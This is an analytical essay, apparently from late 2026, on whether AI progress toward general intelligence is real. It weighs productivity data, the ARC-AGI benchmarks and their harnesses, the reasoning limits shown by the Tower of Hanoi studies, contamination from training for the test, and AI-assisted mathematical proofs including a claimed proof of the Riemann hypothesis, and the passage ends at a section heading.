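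Faster coding doesn't guarantee more software. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but releases by only 30%, with no matching increase in downloads, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (September 2026). If both figures applied to the same developers, each release would take more than twice as much activity as before. The extra activity may include both useful work on quality and code that nobody needed. Downloads are even harder to increase, because potential users have no more time than before.

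Users' impressions vary just as much. In One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Ethan Mollick, who studies how people use AI at work, describes asking Fable 5.2 to turn a tiny keyboard with light-up keys into a games console. The model worked out how to control the keyboard from the code of two existing apps and wrote six playable games at the first attempt. He calls it almost AGI, by a definition limited to intellectual tasks on a computer. Zvi agrees in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* that it excels at difficult jobs, but finds it not appreciably better than Opus 5.5 for most purposes. GPT-6.2 Astra got a mostly negative reception despite its high scores. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Zvi complains that it solves extremely hard problems and then misunderstands what the user wanted.

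### Why output lags behind capability

Someone usually has to check a model's work, and a better model saves little time until the checking gets easier too. Suppose a task takes an employee 60 minutes. She lets a model try it, checks the result, and does the task herself if the result is no good. With a chance p that the model's work is acceptable, the task takes her on average

checking time + 60 × (1 − p)

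| Chance of acceptable work | If checking takes 15 minutes | If checking takes 45 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 60 min | 90 min |
| 50% | 45 min | 75 min |
| 80% | 27 min | 57 min |
| 95% | 18 min | 48 min |

The first column represents work like fixing a bug in a program with good tests, and the second represents work more like designing an experiment. In the second, a model that improves from 50% to 80% has made enormous progress but saves only three minutes. The largest saving comes when the employee trusts the model enough to stop checking, which for many kinds of work takes far more than 95%. Models could improve steadily on such a task for years before anyone's output changed, and then output could change quickly.

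If this explanation is right, output should rise first where work is easy to check, so the explanation can't excuse every lack of results. The developers' experience fits so far, since code is easy to test and coding activity has risen much more than finished releases. Releasing a program also involves judgments that can't be settled by testing, such as whether it does what customers want.

### What the sceptics can still claim

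In *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (September 2026), the technology writer Ramez Naam looks for signs that AI has begun to speed up its own development, and he reads OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat. His argument doesn't depend on progress having slowed. The ECI partly supports him. It has followed a roughly straight line since 2024, while spending on compute has grown much faster and models have taken over a growing share of the laboratories' coding. If AI were greatly speeding up AI research, the line might be expected to bend upwards.

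The weakness of this argument is that nobody knows what a straight line on the ECI means. A convenient choice of formula, rather than a fact about intelligence, makes equal steps on the index multiply the odds of success on a given test by the same factor. METR's time horizons, which are measured in hours, grew exponentially over the same period. Naam's point about research tasks is harder to dismiss, because Hong and colleagues also found that models did worst at designing experiments and interpreting the results.

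Marcus expected Astra to struggle with open-ended work, and the results at Epoch AI support his prediction. But they don't suggest that models stopped becoming more useful, since Epoch AI now uses a model for a task its staff used to do.

The claim that capability gains slowed after GPT-5 has not held up on either of the main measures. The evidence supports a narrower claim, that people's finished work improved much less than the scores did, especially where success depends on judgement. Ord expects "appreciable slowing in 2027+", as the cheap ways of adding compute run out. Data through the end of 2026 cannot refute that forecast, but if it is right, the record ECI score should rise by clearly fewer than 14 points in 2027.

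## Can the models solve problems unlike their training data?

Rising scores are weaker evidence of progress toward AGI if each gain comes from practice on that kind of task. Suppose training a model on tax returns and contracts makes it good at both but doesn't help it with unfamiliar jobs. The developer could raise the model's average score every year by training it on more jobs and never reach generality, because there would always be another job. If practice on many tasks also helps with tasks the model wasn't trained for, as Amodei expects, more training might be enough.

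ARC Prize's technical report *ARC-AGI-3* (March 2026) leans towards the sceptics. It argues that reasoning models can automate any field in which the underlying model has enough knowledge and a program can check answers exactly. In other fields, people first have to collect the data and build the checker. By contrast, the report says human reasoning isn't bound by knowledge of a field. That is an exaggeration, since a doctor reasons much better about a rash than about a faulty gearbox. But people can usually make some progress on wholly unfamiliar problems, and the three ARC-AGI tests try to measure that ability.

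### From coloured grids to games

ARC-AGI-1, which Chollet introduced in 2019, is a set of puzzles made of coloured grids. The solver sees a few pairs of grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. In one puzzle, green lines run across a black background, and some form closed loops. In the finished grids, the space inside each loop is yellow. Anyone who can tell inside from outside can find the rule, and book knowledge doesn't help. Each puzzle has a different rule, so a system can't succeed just by memorising old answers.

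People take about 30 seconds on an ARC-AGI-1 puzzle and about five minutes on one from ARC-AGI-2, which ARC Prize released in March 2025. The ARC-AGI-2 puzzles have the same format, but a solver may have to apply several rules in sequence or treat a shape as a symbol for something else. ARC Prize had more than 400 untrained people try the puzzles to make sure that humans could solve all of them.

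ARC-AGI-3 replaced the puzzles with simple video games in March 2026. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells and can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody explains the rules or the goal. In one game, clicking on certain cells lengthens, shortens or rotates coloured parts of a mechanism, and the player has to discover which cells are the controls and what finishes the level. Quick reactions don't help, because nothing moves until the player acts. The games also contain no words, numbers or conventions such as green for "go".

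ARC Prize had 10 members of the public try each game and kept it only if at least two of them completed every level. So when ARC Prize says humans can solve 100% of the games, it means that some people solved each one, not that a typical person would solve them all.

A system's score for a level depends on how many actions it needs:

level score = (human actions ÷ system's actions)²

The human figure is the median number of actions among players who finished the level. If that figure is 10, a system that takes 20 actions scores 25%, and one that takes 50 scores 4%. ARC Prize stops a run at five times the human figure, so a system could finish every level of every game and still score only 4%. Later levels count for more, so the first level of a five-level game is worth only a fifteenth of the total.

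Claude Opus 4.6 had the best launch score, 0.5%. A system would get that score by finishing only the first level of every game with about 3.7 times as many actions as a person. The models really were very bad at these games, though squaring the ratio makes them look even worse. (The scores first reported were slightly different. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* had Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview in front with 0.37%, when the human standard was still the second-best of the ten players.)

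### Three tests in seven years

| Test | Released | Early score | Later scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2019 | about 20% (2020) | 53.5% (2024 contest); 87.5% (o3, December 2024) |
| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | 3% (May 2025) | 37.6% (Claude Opus 4.5, end of 2025); 92.5% (July 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | 0.5% (March 2026) | 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the harness (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) |

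Several generations of larger and larger language models failed to solve ARC-AGI-1. The *ARC-AGI-3* report says that even the latest models still did poorly on it in March 2026 unless they could reason before answering. This counts against the view that scaling up pretraining is enough to produce AGI, because most people find these puzzles easy.

OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 87.5% on ARC-AGI, which Chollet, the test's creator, called a genuine breakthrough. *Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence* (2025) questions whether the test measures intelligence at all. It argues that a system can solve the puzzles by trying huge numbers of combinations of known operations, a method that rarely works in ordinary life, where people can't test every solution in advance. The winner of the 2020 ARC contest scored about 20% in much this way, using brute-force search and no language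 model.

A small experiment also suggests that a middling score on ARC-AGI-1 doesn't require general intelligence. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde describes training a small transformer from scratch on only the puzzles, for an hour and a half on one graphics card. The model solved 44% of the public evaluation puzzles. Vakde notes that every concept needed to solve the evaluation puzzles also appears in the training puzzles. The same approach solved only 7% on ARC-AGI-2.

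Models took much less time to solve most of ARC-AGI-2. By the end of 2025, Opus 4.5 could solve 37.6% of it at $2.20 a puzzle, according to ARC Prize (2025), and the leading score passed 90% in July 2026.

### Astra's two scores

A game can last for hundreds of moves, and GPT-6 Astra's two scores come from setups that kept different information between moves. ARC Prize's Standard harness kept only the notes the model wrote. The Provider Adapter also preserved the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next, and condensed the conversation when it grew too long.

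ARC Prize ran Astra at six levels of reasoning effort, including these five:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra did better with the adapter and reasoning switched off than at maximum effort without the adapter. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* takes this as a sign of how much the harness contributed. With reasoning off, there should be little hidden reasoning to preserve, so much of the advantage probably comes from keeping a record of earlier screens and moves. Astra could evidently work the games out, but without that record it seems to have lost track of what it had discovered.

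TNW also admits to having spread a misleading comparison between Astra's 99.9% and the 7.8% scored by OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol used the Standard harness, so the fair comparison is with Astra's 62.7% on the same harness, which is still eight times Sol's score.

How much of this an "LLM alone" achieved depends on how the term is defined. If it means a model with pretraining only, neither score counts, because that definition excludes Astra even with reasoning set to none.

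The 99.9% is hardest to judge under the trained-model reading. One reason to count it is that the adapter gives no advice about the games and preserves only what the model has already seen or produced. Another is that the people who took the test had memories too. The reason not to count it is that ordinary software outside the network does the preserving, which sceptics say a network with fixed weights can't do for itself. A strict sceptic should also doubt whether the 62.7% counts, since the Standard harness stores the notes. There is no score for a model that kept nothing between moves, and demanding one would be odd, because a person with no memory couldn't play either.

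If the test is of the whole system, the 99.9% plainly counts, but it is then unclear how much of the intelligence came from the people who built the harness. Researchers at Duke University wrote a harness after studying three of the public games. It raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, but the score on another game stayed at 0%. ARC Prize made the same point with a harness that scores 100% on the public games by replaying recorded human moves. OpenAI's adapter is much less open to this objection because it consists of general features for managing long conversations.

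In March, ARC Prize said it wouldn't use harnesses for its official scores. It now reports both results because it thinks they measure different things, although it still thinks a future AGI should need only the Standard harness. ARC Prize also predicted in March that the best general ideas from harnesses would move into the models, as step-by-step reasoning did with o1. If that happens to memory, the trained-model and whole-system readings will lead to the same answer on tests like this one.

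### Why ARC Prize doesn't call this AGI

Greg Kamradt, ARC Prize's president, said in a statement OpenAI published with the launch that Astra was "effectively reaching human parity on the benchmark". If anything, the comparison understates how well Astra did against ordinary people, because the human standard leaves out everyone who failed to finish a level.

But ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, and these games cover a narrow range of skills. In the games, the same action in the same situation always has the same effect, and every level has a definite end. Someone who takes over a struggling restaurant might see a new menu fail in March and succeed in June, and the job has no definite end.

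The efficiency score doesn't include cost. At maximum effort, Astra's run of 55 games in the Standard harness cost $26,098, or about $475 a game. ARC Prize paid its human players roughly $13 per game attempted, before bonuses. The gap will probably shrink as computing gets cheaper, so it isn't strong evidence about the method's eventual limits.

ARC Prize said in September that it was exploring how future tests might measure open-ended innovation and an AI system's ability to improve itself. Both will be hard to score, because a fixed answer key can't cover inventions nobody has thought of.

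### The Tower of Hanoi

The ARC-AGI tests use unfamiliar problems. *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), a paper by Apple researchers, instead tested models on steadily longer versions of well-known puzzles. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, using a third as a spare. The player may move only one disk at a time and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. With N disks, the shortest solution takes 2^N − 1 moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles the work. The method stays the same, so someone who has mastered five disks should be able to solve eight with more patience.

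The reasoning models of early 2025 solved small versions of the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, but their accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight disks. Giving them the algorithm didn't help much. Beyond a certain puzzle size, they also wrote fewer tokens. The Apple researchers saw this as a limit on how the models reason.

Critics replied that the models had run out of room to write their answers. A Tower of Hanoi puzzle with 15 disks requires 32,767 moves, and listing them would take more than 300,000 tokens at ten tokens a move. *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) describes a preliminary test in which models instead wrote a short program to print the moves, with very high accuracy and in under 5,000 tokens. The models therefore knew the method, but the program is a standard exercise in programming courses, so the test isn't evidence that they can solve unfamiliar problems.

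Output limits don't explain the collapse itself. *The Illusion of Thinking* points out that a puzzle with seven or eight disks takes only about 100 to 200 moves, well within those limits. With ten disks, the models typically made their first wrong move within the first 100 of about 1,000 moves, and with eight, at around move 40.

A small, constant rate of slips could explain much of it. If the model makes independent mistakes and never corrects them, LeCun's formula for accumulating errors gives these chances of a perfect solution:

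| Disks | Moves | 1% error per move | 0.1% error per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% | 88% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% |

In the 1% column, performance drops sharply between five and eight disks, even though the imaginary solver understands the puzzle equally well at every size. Its first mistake would come after about 100 moves on average, which roughly matches the Apple result for ten disks. The eight-disk failures came earlier than this, and occasional mistakes don't explain why the models wrote less on the hardest versions. Still, the experiment is better evidence that these models couldn't carry out a long procedure reliably than that they couldn't understand one.

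In River Crossing, another of the Apple puzzles, pairs of people have to cross a river in a small boat, with restrictions on who may be left with whom. Some versions had no solution, so the models were bound to fail. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) reran the test using only solvable versions, and models solved puzzles with more than 100 pairs. It also repeated the Tower of Hanoi in smaller steps, to rule out output limits as the cause, and the models still had trouble at around eight disks.

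These reruns used models from 2025, so the collapse points are weak evidence about Astra. A current coding agent could also write a program to solve the puzzle and run it, which makes the puzzle trivial if the question is about the whole system, including its tools.

### Robots with the same puzzle

In early 2026, Duggan, Lorang and Lu at Tufts University compared two approaches to solving the Tower of Hanoi with simulated robots. One was π0, a vision-language-action model (VLA), which turns camera images and written instructions directly into movements. The other used a symbolic planner to choose the moves and neural networks to carry them out.

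| | Planner with neural networks | Best VLA |
|---|---|---|
| Three blocks | 95% | 34% |
| Four blocks, not seen in training | 78% | 0% |
| Training time | 34 minutes | more than a day and a half |

The four-block result is the best evidence about novelty. The usual solution takes 7 moves with three blocks and 15 with four. If the VLA had understood the puzzle and only made occasional errors in its moves, its success rate should have dropped from 34% with three blocks to about 10% with four. According to Tufts University's *New AI Models Could Slash Energy Use While Dramatically Improving Performance*, it failed every time. This suggests that it hadn't learned the general method, unless it made very few attempts. The hybrid fell to 78%, somewhat below the 90% predicted by the same calculation, so it wasn't perfectly robust either.

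In *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI*, Marcus welcomes the study as support for hybrids. It does support them for robotics, but it shows much less about language models. A VLA extends a language model with sight and movement, and Matthias Scheutz, who works on the project, says it relies on statistics from its training examples "like an LLM". But he also told Tech Briefs that his team doesn't use ordinary LLMs. Reasoning models handled the four-disk Tower of Hanoi in text without much trouble, so the VLA's failure may have come from learning to plan and move at the same time with limited training. The comparison also favours the hybrid, because the puzzle is very well suited to a planner that works from explicit rules. A better test of Marcus's argument would have an LLM plan the moves in writing and the same networks the hybrid used carry them out.

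### Training for the test

ARC Prize believes that developers have trained for ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, intentionally or not. A developer can have a model invent and solve similar puzzles, check the answers with a program, and train the model on the reasoning that worked. After millions of these puzzles, a test puzzle that is meant to be new may closely resemble one the model has practised. The winner of the 2025 contest openly used synthetic puzzles and reached 24% on ARC-AGI-2 with a model of only 4 billion parameters.

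ARC Prize's best evidence about the large models comes from a test of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. The prompt gave the puzzles as grids of numbers and mentioned neither ARC-AGI nor colours. Yet the model's reasoning referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, which are the colours ARC-AGI uses for those numbers. The model must have learned the format well. That doesn't mean it had seen the private puzzles, and learning the format isn't enough to work out a new rule.

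For ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize published only 25 of the 135 games and made the private ones harder than those and deliberately different from them. A developer could still train a model on thousands of invented games with the same grid and controls. ARC Prize wants its official scores to cover only systems that haven't been prepared this way, but it can't see what a company has trained on.

If OpenAI did prepare Astra in this way, the result would be weaker evidence that it can solve unfamiliar problems, but still some evidence, because Astra would have had to discover the rules of each private game. Practice would have taught it how to explore unfamiliar games, which is a fairly general skill. Its play in the new Slay the Spire game also suggests that it can cope with games outside ARC Prize's format. These scores don't show whether the skill extends beyond games.

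The charge also has some support outside ARC-AGI. Hospodářské noviny's *Google má opět nejlepší AI na světě* reports that Chinese open models' scores fell by tens of per cent when Artificial Analysis added many secret tasks to its index. Training for the old public tests would explain the drop, but the new tasks were also deliberately ambiguous, so these models may just be worse at ambiguous work.

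Models did badly on both of the later ARC-AGI tests at first and well within a year and a half. This timing doesn't show whether they improved through targeted practice or more generally. ARC Prize designs every version to be "easy for humans, hard for AI", as *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) puts it. A test made of problems that current models find hard will always begin with low scores, so any later improvement, general or targeted, will look dramatic.

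A fair test needs more than new, private problems. Its designers would also have to choose the problems without first checking which ones models fail, and use several unrelated formats so that a system couldn't pass just by practising on coloured grids. They would need to retire problems quickly too, because even ARC Prize's semi-private games pass through a developer's servers each time it tests a model, which carries a small risk of leaks.

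None of this would show how much a company had trained its model on similar tasks. The cleanest test would be for a developer to train two copies of the same model, one without the similar tasks, and publish both scores. If the copy trained without them did nearly as well, the case for generality would be much stronger. Only the companies can run that experiment, and they have little commercial reason to.

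Outsiders can partly test whether a model can solve problems unlike its training data by giving it problems that nobody has solved. The model can't have memorised the answers, but it may have been trained on every method they require.

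## What the mathematical results of 2026 show

Mathematics has many unsolved problems on which to test a model, though some turn out to have published solutions that experts missed. In October 2025, Kevin Weil of OpenAI announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists them, replied that GPT-5 had only found existing solutions he hadn't known about. The episode fit the sceptics' long-standing claim that LLMs recombine what people already know and can't discover anything.

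In May 2026, OpenAI announced that an LLM had resolved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points in a set can be exactly one unit apart. Understanding AI calls it the first somewhat famous problem an LLM had solved. Erdős left more than a thousand problems, and some stayed open mainly because few people had tried them, so solving one doesn't always mean much.

Models also ran out of hard test questions. On FrontierMath Tier 4, Epoch AI's set of research-level problems, the best score was about 5% in July 2025. QbitAI, a Chinese technology outlet, reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on a corrected version with 43 problems and then solved the last one that no AI had managed. But the people who wrote those problems knew the answers, so the score shows great skill and not discovery. The results on open problems are better evidence:

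| Result | Announced in 2026 | What outsiders have to go on |
|---|---|---|
| Navier–Stokes equations can break down under an outside force (OpenAI) | 8 September | A Lean proof that passed its checks, and a paper that doesn't match it |
| More than 700 manuscripts (OpenAI) | 6 October | Lean proofs for many; the others may contain errors |
| Kakeya conjecture; Exponential Time Hypothesis (OpenAI) | 26 October | The model's published output |
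| Yang–Mills theory exists (OpenAI) | 26 October | Almost nothing, as OpenAI is withholding the proof |
| Riemann hypothesis (Levent Alpöge with Claude) | 20 November | A Lean proof that several independent programs have accepted |

Lean is a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check.

### OpenAI's results

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million, one of its seven Millennium Prizes, for settling whether a smooth flow can ever break down, for instance by reaching infinite speed in a finite time. OpenAI's agents showed that it can when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. The official wording allows such a force, but a breakdown without one would be a stronger result, and mathematicians still argue about whether the proof answers the original question, according to Superinteressante's *Um brasileiro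 nos bastidores de uma revolução na matemática*.

Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University released related results on the same day as OpenAI. Their work built on a strategy that the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had pursued for several years, so its basic idea came from people. In November, Alpöge and Buckmaster announced a stronger solution than OpenAI's.

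On 6 October, a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge published a study showing that OpenAI's Lean code didn't match its paper, as Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports. Hansen thinks the code contains a real solution. OpenAI says its models may have come up with two different proofs.

OpenAI's October manuscripts number 706 according to Understanding AI, 719 according to Mehta's *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics*, and 722 according to The Next Web. The manuscripts came from the same unreleased model as the Navier–Stokes proof, and OpenAI warned that the results without Lean proofs could contain errors. It is also hard to judge the model's reliability from the number of successes without knowing how many problems it tried.

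Later that month OpenAI extended the proof of the Kakeya conjecture, about the space needed to turn an infinitely thin needle, from three dimensions to any number. It also announced a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which concerns how fast any algorithm can solve certain problems. Outsiders can study both results, but OpenAI gave its 1,147-page proof about Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics, to a committee of five physicists. The committee wants to be convinced that the proof is correct before releasing it, so for now the result is only a claim.

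### What the Riemann hypothesis states

The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, concerns how evenly the prime numbers are spread out. It is a statement about the zeta function:

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + 1/4^s + …

Every whole number is a product of primes in exactly one way, and this lets mathematicians rewrite the sum using only primes:

ζ(s) = the product, over all primes p, of 1 ÷ (1 − 1/p^s)

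Both formulas work when s is greater than 1. Riemann extended the function to complex numbers, which have a real part and an imaginary part, and asked where it equals zero. It equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, which mathematicians call the trivial zeros. His hypothesis is that every other zero has a real part of 1/2, which puts them all on a single line.

The positions of the zeros determine how far the primes can stray from their expected number. There is a standard estimate, called li(x), of how many primes there are up to x. If the hypothesis is true, then for any x above about 2,700

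error in the estimate < √x × ln x ÷ (8π)

There are 37,607,912,018 primes up to a trillion, and the estimate is off by 38,263. If the hypothesis is true, the error must be below about 1.1 million. If a zero had real part 0.9, the error could grow roughly like x^0.9 instead of √x. Computers had checked trillions of zeros and found them all on the line, but there are infinitely many, so checking them individually could never prove the hypothesis.

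### What Alpöge did and what Claude did

The new proof descends from one that Sergei Stepanov found in 1969 for a similar but simpler problem. Stepanov wanted to show that certain equations have few solutions. He built a polynomial that is zero at every solution, and arranged for each of these zeros to count many times over. A polynomial of degree d has at most d zeros, including repeats, so

number of solutions ≤ degree ÷ repeats per solution

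If a polynomial of degree 1,000 has a zero repeated ten times at each solution, there can be at most 100 solutions. A repeated zero of a polynomial is also a zero of its derivative. For example, (x − 3)² and its derivative are both zero at x = 3. Whole numbers don't have derivatives, so the method doesn't carry over directly to Riemann's problem.

Alpöge writes in a short letter published with the proof that he had planned since his student days to attempt the problem. By his account, he recognised one of OpenAI's results as Stepanov's method without the repeats and thought of combining two techniques that worked in a simplified setting. He then guided Claude to the corresponding setting for the real problem.

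After that, Alpöge says, Claude "far outpaced" him. To replace the missing repeats, they used a chain of theta lifts, which turn one highly symmetric function into another. For a sum over the numbers up to X, Claude suggested a chain of √X lifts, so a sum up to a million would need 1,000. Alpöge had little mastery of some of the mathematics this required. He warns that his descriptions of the parts Claude worked out come partly from a machine-written summary and "might make zero sense".

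The work ran from 6 October to 16 November and used an internal version of Claude, according to MeteoWeb's *L'ipotesi di Riemann spiegata agli esseri umani* (2026). Alpöge works for Anthropic, which makes Claude, and he announced the proof in the week the company went public. He called the timing "horrible" and said the cynical explanation of it was false. Others can check the proof, but readers have to take his word for who contributed what.

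### Seventeen million lines of Lean

Alpöge didn't publish a paper. He published 17 million lines of Lean, split into 175,187 files with an average of about 97 lines each.

In Lean, one has to justify even very simple steps. To prove that the sum of two even numbers is even, one writes the numbers as 2m and 2n, shows that 2m + 2n equals 2(m + n), and cites the rule that permits this. A large part of Lean helps people and AI systems write such proofs. A small part called the kernel checks only that every step follows from the rules, not whether it is interesting or necessary, so it can check a proof that no person has read.

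On 21 November, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) expressed "full confidence" in the proof. (Mathlib is Lean's shared library of mathematics.) The communities confirmed that the code states the hypothesis correctly, using a definition that number theorists had already vetted and Alpöge hadn't written. Dozens of people had compiled the code without errors. Two tools confirmed that the code proves exactly Mathlib's statement, and several independent checkers accepted the whole argument.

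The independent checkers matter because Lean has had bugs. In September, Trail of Bits' *A "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) described one that let a false proof pass in every stable version up to 4.33.1. Sutherland's *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) lists 4.33.1 as the version he used to compile Alpöge's files, but he also ran checkers written separately by other people, and they accepted the proof too. According to ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann*, two of the checkers used on the proof have been formally proved unable to accept a false proof.

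### Making the proof readable

Alpöge admits that "the Lean is full of garbage", as Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle* reports. He also apologised for joking that a written version ran to more than 250,000 pages, which many news outlets took literally.

Five days after the announcement, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic used Claude to produce two shorter versions, according to Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026). One has about 300,000 lines and is meant to be readable. The other has about 76,000, less than a two-hundredth of the original length. Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, has been writing an explanation with help from several AI systems. His draft of 22 November had 265 pages and was incomplete. On 2 December, Olga Holtz of Berkeley published "The Riemann Hypothesis for humans", a six-page note on the central argument.

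In its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026) of 4 December, the Clay Mathematics Institute called the announcement a moment of "enormous historic significance" but said it expected the path to rigorous human understanding to be "arduous". Forshaw (2026), in *What does AI's proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?*, reports that the institute's president, Martin Bridson, said "We haven't decided" when asked about the prize. The rules require publication in a suitable outlet, at least two years of scrutiny and general acceptance among mathematicians, so Clay couldn't award the money before the end of 2028.

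Alessandro Maria Masullo wrote a rival proof of more than 900 pages without AI. He says it is far from ready.

### Mathematicians' objections

International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that James Maynard, who won a Fields Medal for his work on primes, was "super excited" that someone had solved the problem but found it "slightly unsatisfying" that the proof came from AI. Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto thought the proof was extremely likely to be correct but said that nobody understood it yet.

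Terence Tao, another Fields medallist, had made a broader objection in a lecture on 9 October. He argued that solving problems is only a means to other ends, and that "blind optimization" of it was now harming mathematics, according to The Indian Express' *As AI solves complex maths problems, researchers ask*. People who spend decades on a famous problem develop methods that are useful elsewhere, but they may have less reason to do so if a model produces the answer first. The quick work by Sernau, Rubinstein and Holtz partly answers this objection, since it suggests that people can extract the ideas from a machine's proof afterwards, though nobody knows yet whether this will teach them as much.

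Other complaints are about the companies. OpenAI reportedly spent $15 million on the Navier–Stokes result and ran 10,000 AI systems in parallel, which few universities could afford. A group called the Association for Human Mathematics protested against presenting such work as progress in the discipline. Other researchers dismissed the protest as mathematicians protecting their profession. Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, compares the new systems to the calculator, which probably upset people who were good at mental arithmetic when it was introduced.

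Most of these objections could be right no matter how capable the models are. But the lack of understanding also makes the claim about recombination harder to judge, because mathematicians can't say how much of an argument is new until they can follow all of it.

### Did Claude discover anything?

There was no published proof of the Riemann hypothesis for an LLM to repeat, so the sceptics were wrong if they meant that LLMs only repeat what they have read. They may be right about this proof if they meant that LLMs combine existing ideas. Alpöge describes it as a descendant of Stepanov's and says that he set out to combine two techniques.

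A clearer example is an earlier result from August, when Alpöge and a colleague, Furman, used Claude to show that more than two thirds of the zeta function's zeros lie on the critical line. The previous record was slightly more than five twelfths. In *Zeros of the Riemann Zeta Function on the Critical Line*, Ye (2026) then reached a similar result from two older papers and asked whether somebody could have combined their methods 26 years before Claude's result, which would mean the necessary ideas were already in print.

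But human mathematicians also make discoveries by combining ideas. Tao told Patel in March that people prize problems like the Riemann hypothesis because they expect a solution to need either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas. Finding a connection that experts have missed for decades is a discovery by ordinary standards. The sceptics would need to say what else a discovery requires, such as inventing a new concept or asking a new question. The proof may contain new concepts, but it addresses a question that Riemann had already asked.

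People had named this result in advance as a milestone. That makes it harder to explain, as one could explain AI's earlier successes, by saying that models had solved whichever famous problems happened to suit them. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that AI could become extremely dangerous, makes this point in a commentary by Zvi. Hardly anyone expected the proof so soon. Five weeks earlier, Tao had suggested "maybe 2050", and a week before the announcement, forecasters on the website Metaculus still expected it in 2035.

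### The checker and the expert

Mathematics suits AI partly because a program can reject wrong proofs. Suppose one attempt in a thousand is correct. With a perfect checker, 5,000 attempts give a 99.3% chance of finding at least one correct proof. A reviewer who accepts every correct answer but also 1% of the wrong ones would accept about 5 correct answers and 50 wrong ones from the same number of attempts. Most fields have only reviewers of this kind, and many of those make more mistakes.

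Yudkowsky expects the same methods to work for anything one can definitely test, including improvements to AI itself. Understanding AI raises the possibility that models will solve the hardest mathematical problems and still struggle to plan a wedding. The Riemann proof doesn't settle this. Claude's idea about the length of the chain is some evidence of judgement, because Lean can check a step but can't suggest a strategy. Still, Claude and Alpöge could find out within weeks whether the idea worked, whereas a company may never learn whether a different strategy would have been better. Driving, LeCun's usual example of what machines lack, differs from both mathematics and business strategy because it takes physical skill.

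An "LLM alone" also probably didn't prove the hypothesis. The whole-system reading includes Lean, which is part of the harness, but no reading includes Alpöge. He chose the problem, spotted a lead in OpenAI's work and steered Claude to the right setting. The proof shows what an exceptional expert and a model can do together. Anthropic could test how much the expert mattered by giving the same internal model the problem, Lean and the literature available in early October, with no further guidance. Testing future models this way wouldn't be fair, because their training data will probably include accounts of the proof.

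OpenAI's results may be closer to unaided work, since the company credits them to its agents. But people decided which results to publish, and outsiders can't tell how much help the model had.

### Hassabis's relativity test

In January 2026, Hassabis said that solving Erdős problems was still far from true invention. He has proposed a harder test, in which a model trained only on knowledge up to 1911 would have to derive general relativity, the theory of gravity Einstein completed in 1915.

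The Riemann hypothesis is far harder than most Erdős problems, but in both cases somebody had already stated the question. Mathlib states the Riemann hypothesis in one line. Einstein, by contrast, had to decide what a new theory of gravity should explain, and no program could have checked whether each step was right. He did have one number to aim for, because astronomers knew that Mercury's orbit shifts about 43 arcseconds a century more than Newton's theory predicts.

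A model trained on material up to 1911 could draw on Einstein's argument that gravity and acceleration have the same local effects, and on the geometry he would later need for general relativity. Deriving the theory from there would still be much stronger evidence of invention than proving a famous conjecture. A contested preprint on quantum gravity doesn't provide such evidence because it remains unverified.

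Hassabis's test would be difficult to run well. Far less text survives from before 1911 than developers now use for pretraining, so a model might fail for lack of training data. It might also succeed only because an old book in that data included a modern editor's footnote about Einstein.

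## What models still lack: lasting learning, learning from little, and physical skill

Elon Musk said the Riemann proof showed that superintelligence had arrived. On 22 November, LeCun replied that this superintelligence still couldn't drive a car in all conditions, "a task that most 17 year olds can learn in 20 hours of practice", even though developers have billions of hours of training data (NDTV, 2026). He added that no robot comes close to what an 8-year-old can do without training.

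LeCun complained that models need far more practice than people do and that they lack physical skill. Hassabis, who is much more hopeful about LLMs, also says they lack continual learning.

### Why a released model stops learning

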